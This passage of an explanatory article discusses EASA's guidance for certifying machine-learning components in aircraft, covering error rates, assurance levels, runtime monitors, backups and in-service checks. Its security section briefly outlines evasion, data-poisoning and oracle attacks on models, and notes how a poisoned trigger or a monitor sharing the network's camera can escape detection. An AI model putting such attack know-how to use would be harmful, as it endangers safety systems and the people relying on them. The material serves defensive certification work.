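There is a case for including a network's error rate in the safety assessment. A network that estimates a position from an image behaves in some ways like a sensor, with errors that vary with the conditions, and engineers routinely describe sensors statistically. It would be absurd to ignore a known error rate of 0.3% because it arises in software. Using the error rate also doesn't replace development assurance, since the constituent still receives an assurance level and must meet the learning assurance objectives.

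Failure rates in a fault tree are given per flight hour, whereas a model's error rate is measured over a set of inputs and changes when the mix of inputs changes. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating the two kinds of probability is challenging and needs further investigation. It cites a 2021 discussion of uncertainty and risk by the certification workgroup of DEEL, a French research project in Toulouse.

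EASA says that the metrics should give a conservative estimate of each failure probability, the generalisation gap should add a margin, and the applicant should take into account that the errors are averages. EASA also points out that uncertainty is not new in this field, since AMC 25.1309 already states that failure data for ordinary components may be too imprecise for accurate estimates and requires engineers to allow for this without compromising safety.

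That precedent supports EASA only in part. A conservative margin works when engineers know roughly how wrong an estimate could be. If a component's failure rate is uncertain by a factor of ten, they can assume the higher rate. In the landing example, the answer changed by a factor of 100,000 depending on whether errors persist, and a margin of 0.1 percentage points does not address that uncertainty. Evidence about how errors cluster matters more here than a tighter bound on their average.

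The same applies to redundancy, since two networks trained on similar images may well misread the same runway. EASA therefore expects the applicant to verify that duplicated items have uncorrelated errors before claiming any benefit.

### What MLEAP found, and the standard to come

EASA left some of these questions to a two-year research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), carried out by Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. Its results, published in May 2024, are the consortium's views and not EASA policy. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested methods on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

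The generalisation bounds for networks of moderate size were precise enough to give confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but they were inconclusive for the deep networks that applications such as runway detection use. Galibert and colleagues also warn that some complexity measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so a model that looks better on them may generalise worse. They recommend supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation and conformal prediction, a technique that attaches a range of plausible answers to each output.

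The project also found a large gap between laboratory metrics and what an aircraft system requires. Precision and recall describe only the technical performance of the machine-learning component. Even the project's 95% accuracy target for damage detection means little without knowing how the errors are distributed. This finding supports the emphasis on step 8 but leaves the translation in step 4 to each applicant's judgement.

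Robustness means acceptable performance when inputs are disturbed or unusual. Most available proofs of robustness are local. They can show that small changes to one particular image will not alter the result, but not that this holds across the whole ODD. Galibert and colleagues therefore advise combining formal proofs with statistical tests. They would consider purely empirical methods, such as field trials, for low-criticality applications.

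An industry standard, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, should eventually make such choices more uniform. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) describes the standard as a process for certifying and approving AI in safety-related products and gives 2026 as the expected year of first publication. It also notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them.

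### Limits on assurance levels

EASA does not rely on these methods for the most critical items. Under Issue 02, it will initially accept an AI/ML constituent only if none of its items needs IDAL A or B. For ground systems, the equivalent limits exclude SWAL 1 and 2, and AL 1 to 3 on a separate scale for ground software. EASA says it set these limits because there is little operational experience with the guidance and some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels still lack a means of compliance. EASA told Halldale that the draft rules in NPA 2025-07 also initially limit the criticality of AI systems.

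EASA also forbids lowering the assurance levels of items inside a constituent. This departs from ARP4754, which allows lower levels when functions are independent. If a catastrophic failure requires errors in two independent functions, ARP4754 allows the manufacturer to develop one to level A and the other to a level as low as C, or both to level B. For a hazardous failure, two independent functions at level C can replace one at level B. Lower levels would be hard to justify within a constituent, because a network and its pre-processing depend on each other and two networks may share the same training data.

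On the scale for large aeroplanes, a hazardous failure condition calls for level B, so a network that could cause one by itself would be unacceptable under Issue 02. Daedalean's landing aid is for general aviation, where certification practice can set lower levels for the same severity. On a larger aircraft, it would probably need an independent conventional function so that no error in the network could mislead the pilot on its own. EASA's wording does not seem to rule this out, since the ban covers reductions within a constituent and different constituents may receive different levels. The agency does not say how much credit an applicant could claim for adding such a function.

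### Information security

A safety assessment covers unintended faults and errors, so deliberate interference requires a separate security assessment. For aircraft, this follows AMC 20-42, EASA's existing guidance on airworthiness information security. The applicant identifies the risks, reduces them to an acceptable level and verifies that the protection works. Objectives IS-01 to IS-03 apply these three steps to threats specific to machine learning.

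IS-01 covers both the system and its data sets. EASA draws attention to three kinds of attack, using a classification by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA:

- Evasion: the attacker makes small changes to the input that cause a large change in the output, such as a wrong decision.
- Poisoning: the attacker alters data so that the model behaves in a way the attacker has chosen.
- Oracle attacks: the attacker sends the model a series of inputs and studies the outputs. This can expose trade secrets and help to prepare one of the other attacks.

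Under IS-02, the applicant documents the protection against the identified threats, and under IS-03, the applicant verifies that it is effective. Some of this work overlaps with learning assurance, since robustness tests also provide evidence about evasion. Poisoning is harder to find by ordinary testing. If the altered behaviour appears only in response to a particular feature, a test set without that feature will not reveal it.

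Daedalean stores its data on its own infrastructure and uses cryptographic checksums to detect changes. Training may take place on rented cloud computers, which the company does not control in the same way. It therefore checks the integrity of the data throughout training and verifies the finished model without assuming that the training process was sound. These checks are a sensible way to catch corruption on the cloud computers, but they protect less against data that was already poisoned when Daedalean collected it.

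EASA warns that protection against attacks may degrade faster for machine learning than for conventional aviation technology. Researchers are still studying these attacks, and no recognised defence has proved effective in all cases, so a model that resists every attack known at approval may be vulnerable to one discovered later. EASA therefore wants designers to assume that some unforeseen attack will succeed, and to build the system so that it fails safely and securely when that happens.

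## Protecting against the risk that remains

Safety risk mitigation is EASA's extra layer of protection for applications that cannot fully meet the learning assurance and explainability objectives. For example, the developer of a runway-finding network may have good test results but no proof of robustness across the whole ODD. EASA listed the remaining risk in the "AI black box" as a main challenge in Issue 01 (2021). It also wants precautions because AI is new to aviation and has little service experience.

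### Deciding whether protection is needed

Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the evidence is sufficient or whether the remaining risk calls for extra protection. The applicant does this after defining the activities in the other blocks, but need not have finished them, so there is still time to change the architecture. EASA lists five considerations:

- how far the applicant has covered the explainability objectives
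- how far the applicant has covered the learning assurance objectives
- any relevant service experience
- the AI level, since higher levels are more likely to need mitigation
- the criticality of the AI/ML constituent, since more critical functions are also more likely to need it

The applicant should also review where the evidence is only qualitative. Service experience strengthens that evidence slowly. After 10,000 flight hours without a failure, the applicant can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 per 10,000 hours. That limit is still 30 times the acceptable probability for a major failure condition on a large aeroplane.

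### What mitigation cannot make up for

EASA lets applicants use mitigation only to make up for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments. An applicant that adds a backup must therefore still complete the hazard assessment.

This rule exists because engineers design the protection against failure conditions that the safety assessment has identified. If the assessment missed one, nobody will have told the monitor's designers to look for it. A security gap can also defeat the protection, because an attacker who manipulates a camera image may deceive both the network and a monitor that uses the same camera.

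### Monitoring, backup and the off switch

SRM-02 requires the applicant to provide the protection identified under SRM-01. EASA suggests two means. In the first, a monitor checks the constituent's output in real time. If it finds a problem, it disables the AI-based system and a conventional backup takes over. For example, a landing aid could compare the network's position estimate with satellite navigation and remove its guidance from the display when the two differ too much. The pilot would then continue by eye or abandon the approach.

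The second means lets the end user switch off the AI function so that wrong outputs do not distract them. This is weaker protection, because the user must first notice that something is wrong. A switch helps when a display flickers between two runways, but not when it shows a steady, believable position that is 200 metres off. EASA warns that people will rely more on AI as it becomes more reliable, which makes human error more likely when the AI fails.

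The monitor or the pilot stops some of the network's unintended or unexplainable outputs from having an effect. The benefit depends on how many they catch and on how well the backup works. The network still produces the same outputs, so neither means quite achieves what EASA describes as the purpose of mitigation, which is to minimise the probability that the constituent produces such outputs.

For the longer term, EASA mentions "licensing" an AI-based agent, but does not include it among the means for SRM-02. The word suggests a comparison with pilots, whom authorities license after testing what they can do, without knowing how their brains work. An examiner would learn less from a similar test of a neural network. A pilot who can land in light haze will also recognise a runway with fresh paint, whereas a network that can handle the haze might not. A licence also would not stop a wrong output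 during a flight, so the system would still need a monitor.

### Checking inputs is a separate task

SA-01 already requires the system to recognise inputs outside the OD or ODD, so an applicant who provides only this check adds no protection under SRM-02. The output monitor must also catch errors inside the domain, such as a wrong position calculated from an ordinary image.

Conventional software can easily check whether altitude or speed is within a permitted range. Images are harder to check. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, and each can be within its normal range while the image as a whole is unlike anything in the training data. If the ODD limits haze, the system has to estimate it from the whole image or get it from another source, because no single pixel records it.

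Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types of monitor and apply them to runway detection:

| Type of monitor | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Operating conditions outside the specified limits |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | Inputs that differ from the training data |
| Out-of-model-scope monitor | Signs in the model's internal states or outputs that it is failing |

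The first two largely correspond to the input checks under SA-01, and the third is closest to the output monitor under SRM-02. An applicant may need all three because unfamiliar input is only a rough predictor of error, since a network may handle an unusual runway correctly and fail on a normal one.

Conventional monitors often compare a result with a second source of the same information. Dario and colleagues point out that this is difficult in computer vision, where there may be no straightforward alternative to a neural network. A monitor also cannot rely on the network's own confidence score alone, because networks are often overconfident when they are wrong. Most methods for detecting unfamiliar images come from image classification, and few deal with the harder task of locating an object in the image.

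### Two monitors from aviation research

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes an output monitor that uses a technique from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver usually has more measurements than it needs to calculate a position, so it can check whether they agree. In the landing system, a network locates several known points of the runway in the image. The monitor calculates the mismatch between these points, called the residual, and a large residual suggests that at least one point is wrong.

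The researchers first calculated the residual for ordinary predictions on their validation images, and the results closely followed the theoretical distribution. They then created artificial errors, as if the network had placed the points at the far end of the runway 184 metres in front of their true positions, and compared the residuals to see whether the monitor could separate faulty predictions from normal ones.

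A designer who knows the normal distribution can choose the false alarm rate by setting the alarm threshold. The choice is difficult because even a threshold that only one good image in a thousand exceeds would produce a false alarm about every 100 seconds at ten images a second. The designer could require several alarms in a row, but the warning would come later. A small residual also doesn't guarantee a correct position. If the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, all the points fit together perfectly and the calculated position is still wrong.

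Collision avoidance is an easier case because designers can calculate the right answers in advance. ACAS X, the planned replacement for the present airborne collision avoidance system, looks up its advice to the pilot in very large tables. Even a heavily reduced table for drones exceeds 2 GB, whereas a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. A neural network can compress the table but will get some entries wrong.

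Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested a way to correct a network's errors on two simplified, open-source systems, one giving horizontal advice and the other vertical. They compared each network with the original table at every grid point and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. The combined system uses the stored answer if there is one and the network's answer otherwise. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the table entries, and the corrections raised this to 100%. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

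At the grid points, this design catches every error and raises no false alarms, because it stores only the entries that the network gets wrong. Real aircraft also fly between grid points, where the comparison gives no guarantee. An earlier version of the method checked continuous regions, but only at fixed speeds and for one value of the time to closest approach. Neither version would work for a camera, since no table gives the right answer for every possible image.

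### How much a blind spot matters

Consider a model that fails in 0.3% of its decisions and a monitor that misses 1% of those failures. The share of decisions with an undetected failure is

0.3% × 1% = 0.003%.

This assumes that the monitor is equally good at detecting every kind of failure. If it is blind to a fifth of them and misses 1% of the rest, it misses 20% + 0.8% = 20.8% in total:

0.3% × 20.8% = about 0.062%.

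That is about 21 times more. Improving the monitor's detection of what it can already detect would barely help, because even perfect detection of the other four fifths would leave 0.06%. A second monitor that works on a different principle could help much more.

These figures are per decision, but the safety targets for large aeroplanes are per flight hour, so the applicant must count how often the aircraft is exposed to a possible failure. At one decision per flight hour, a rate of 0.003% is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 300 times the 10⁻⁷ allowed for a hazardous failure condition. At one decision per 1,000 flight hours, it is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which meets the target. Exposure depends on how long failures last as well as on the number of outputs. With 1,200 images per approach and undetected failures that are independent from one image to the next, about 3.5% of approaches would have at least one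 failure. If each failure lasted for a whole approach, the figure would be 0.003%.

False alarms matter too. If the same monitor had no blind spot but rejected 1% of correct decisions, more than three quarters of its alarms would be false. Each false alarm would disable a working system, perhaps close to the ground, and pilots might learn to ignore the warning.

### The new layer needs its own assessment

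EASA expects the applicant to include the mitigation functions in the safety assessment and, if necessary, to define and verify safety requirements for them. Adding a monitor and a backup creates new ways to fail. The monitor might disable a healthy system at a bad moment, or hand over to a backup that had already failed unnoticed.

The requirements may include independence from the AI/ML constituent. Dependence between a network and its monitor can be harder to find than a power supply shared by two sensors. A monitor trained on the same images as the network may have the same gaps, and a backup that uses the same camera will be affected by the same glare. Satellite navigation avoids both problems, but if it shares a runway database with the landing aid, one wrong entry could cause errors in both systems.

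The mitigation may also need a higher assurance level than the network, because only conventional equipment can currently fill the two strictest levels.

### Checking the assumptions in service

Some weaknesses will appear only after approval, and the applicant must prepare for them during design. SA-02 requires the applicant to identify which data the system must record, and SA-03 requires target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether the design assumptions still hold. After approval, the organisation carries out a continuous safety assessment under ORG-03. EASA expects the organisation to look for individual events and for gradual declines that could erode safety margins, consider users' evaluations, and resolve any problems it finds.

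In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA also suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect data drift, a change in the inputs that makes them less like the training data. For example, airports might install different runway lights, or a camera lens might slowly become scratched. Nobody labels images during a flight, so engineers need a reference to find out whether drift has caused errors. For a landing aid, they could compare its recorded positions with the satellite navigation track after the flight.

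A lower threshold reveals a rise in errors sooner but causes more needless investigations. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 approaches a month and the applicant expects two significant position errors in that time. If seven errors in a month trigger an investigation, chance alone will cause a needless investigation about once every 18 years. But if the true error rate triples, the fleet will still stay below the threshold in about 60% of months, and it will take two and a half months on average to trigger an investigation.

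Because the model is frozen, the system cannot correct itself by learning in service. The operator might stop using it in the affected conditions while the developer collects more data and trains a new model. The new model would change an approved design, and EASA notes that such changes may need new classification criteria.

### How much evidence is enough?

One objection to SRM-01 is that EASA does not define sufficient coverage. It also does not weight the five considerations, even though AI level and criticality can support opposite conclusions, as they do for Daedalean's landing aid. Two applicants with the same evidence could therefore reach different decisions.

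Christensen and colleagues describe the standard inconsistently. Their abstract presents fully correct outputs across the grid as an EASA requirement, but their introduction describes the built-in protection as exceeding EASA's requirements. The second description fits SRM-01 better, because SRM-01 requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable.

Quantitative methods offer a partial answer. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) notes that EASA suggests dividing the ODD into small cells and checking the density of data and the stability of the model in each. This becomes difficult as the number of conditions grows, since ten intervals for each of six conditions already give a million cells. The method also measures only how well the data covers the operating conditions, and a complete grid would not show whether an accident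 investigator could understand the model's output. Conventional software assurance depends on judgement too, but that judgement is based on decades of experience.

The European Cockpit Association takes a stricter position than EASA. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. On that view, adding a monitor would not make such a system acceptable, whereas EASA includes its mitigation block partly because some of a system's workings may remain unexplained.

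### Does a good backup make the AI unnecessary?

A conventional backup often does less than the neural network. It may only need to end the operation safely, for example by telling the pilot to abandon an approach, while the network provides the benefit on every normal flight. If the backup can do the whole job safely, the manufacturer could leave out the network and avoid the extra work of getting it approved. The case for doing so is strongest where the two would perform equally well.

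The collision avoidance study uses a different kind of backup, which stores corrections rather than duplicating the network. In the earlier version of the method, the networks took up 122 to 218 MB and the corrections only 39 to 162 kB. Neither the networks nor the corrections could do the job alone, and the full conventional table would not fit in the computer.

The objection remains serious for functions that have no simple, safe way to stop. An aircraft can usually abandon an approach, but a single pilot who depends on an AI assistant during an emergency may have no equivalent fallback.

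### What changes at Level 3

NPA 2025-07 is aimed at Levels 1 and 2, so it does not settle how to protect Level 3 systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* and AVweb both list its subjects as AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Neither summary lists separate mitigation requirements, so it is unclear what will happen to SRM-01 and SRM-02 in the binding rules.

In Issue 02, safety risk mitigation addresses gaps in the evidence at any AI level. Proposed Issue 03 covers Level 3 and, according to mefby, describes safety risk mitigation as managing the dangers of advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight. If the final text keeps this description, EASA will need to clarify what an applicant at Level 1 or 2 should do about incomplete learning assurance.

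The draft adds two forms of oversight, which are linked to the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only after an alert. The monitor is therefore more important than at lower levels, because if it misses a failure, the person may never know that they needed to act. The person also needs enough time and information to take over. EASA acknowledges in its conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

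Under delegated oversight, an independent system emulates the person who would otherwise watch the operation. This is a much larger task than checking whether a few runway points fit together. A conventional oversight system can apply only the rules its designers thought to include. A machine-learning system might recognise a wider range of problems, but the applicant would have to show that it, too, had learned correctly and did not fail in the same situations as the first system.

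The draft also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. If its outputs have no effect, an applicant can gain experience without exposing passengers to its errors. This would help provide the service experience that SRM-01 takes into account, though a shadow trial cannot fully show how people or other aircraft would respond if the system were in control.
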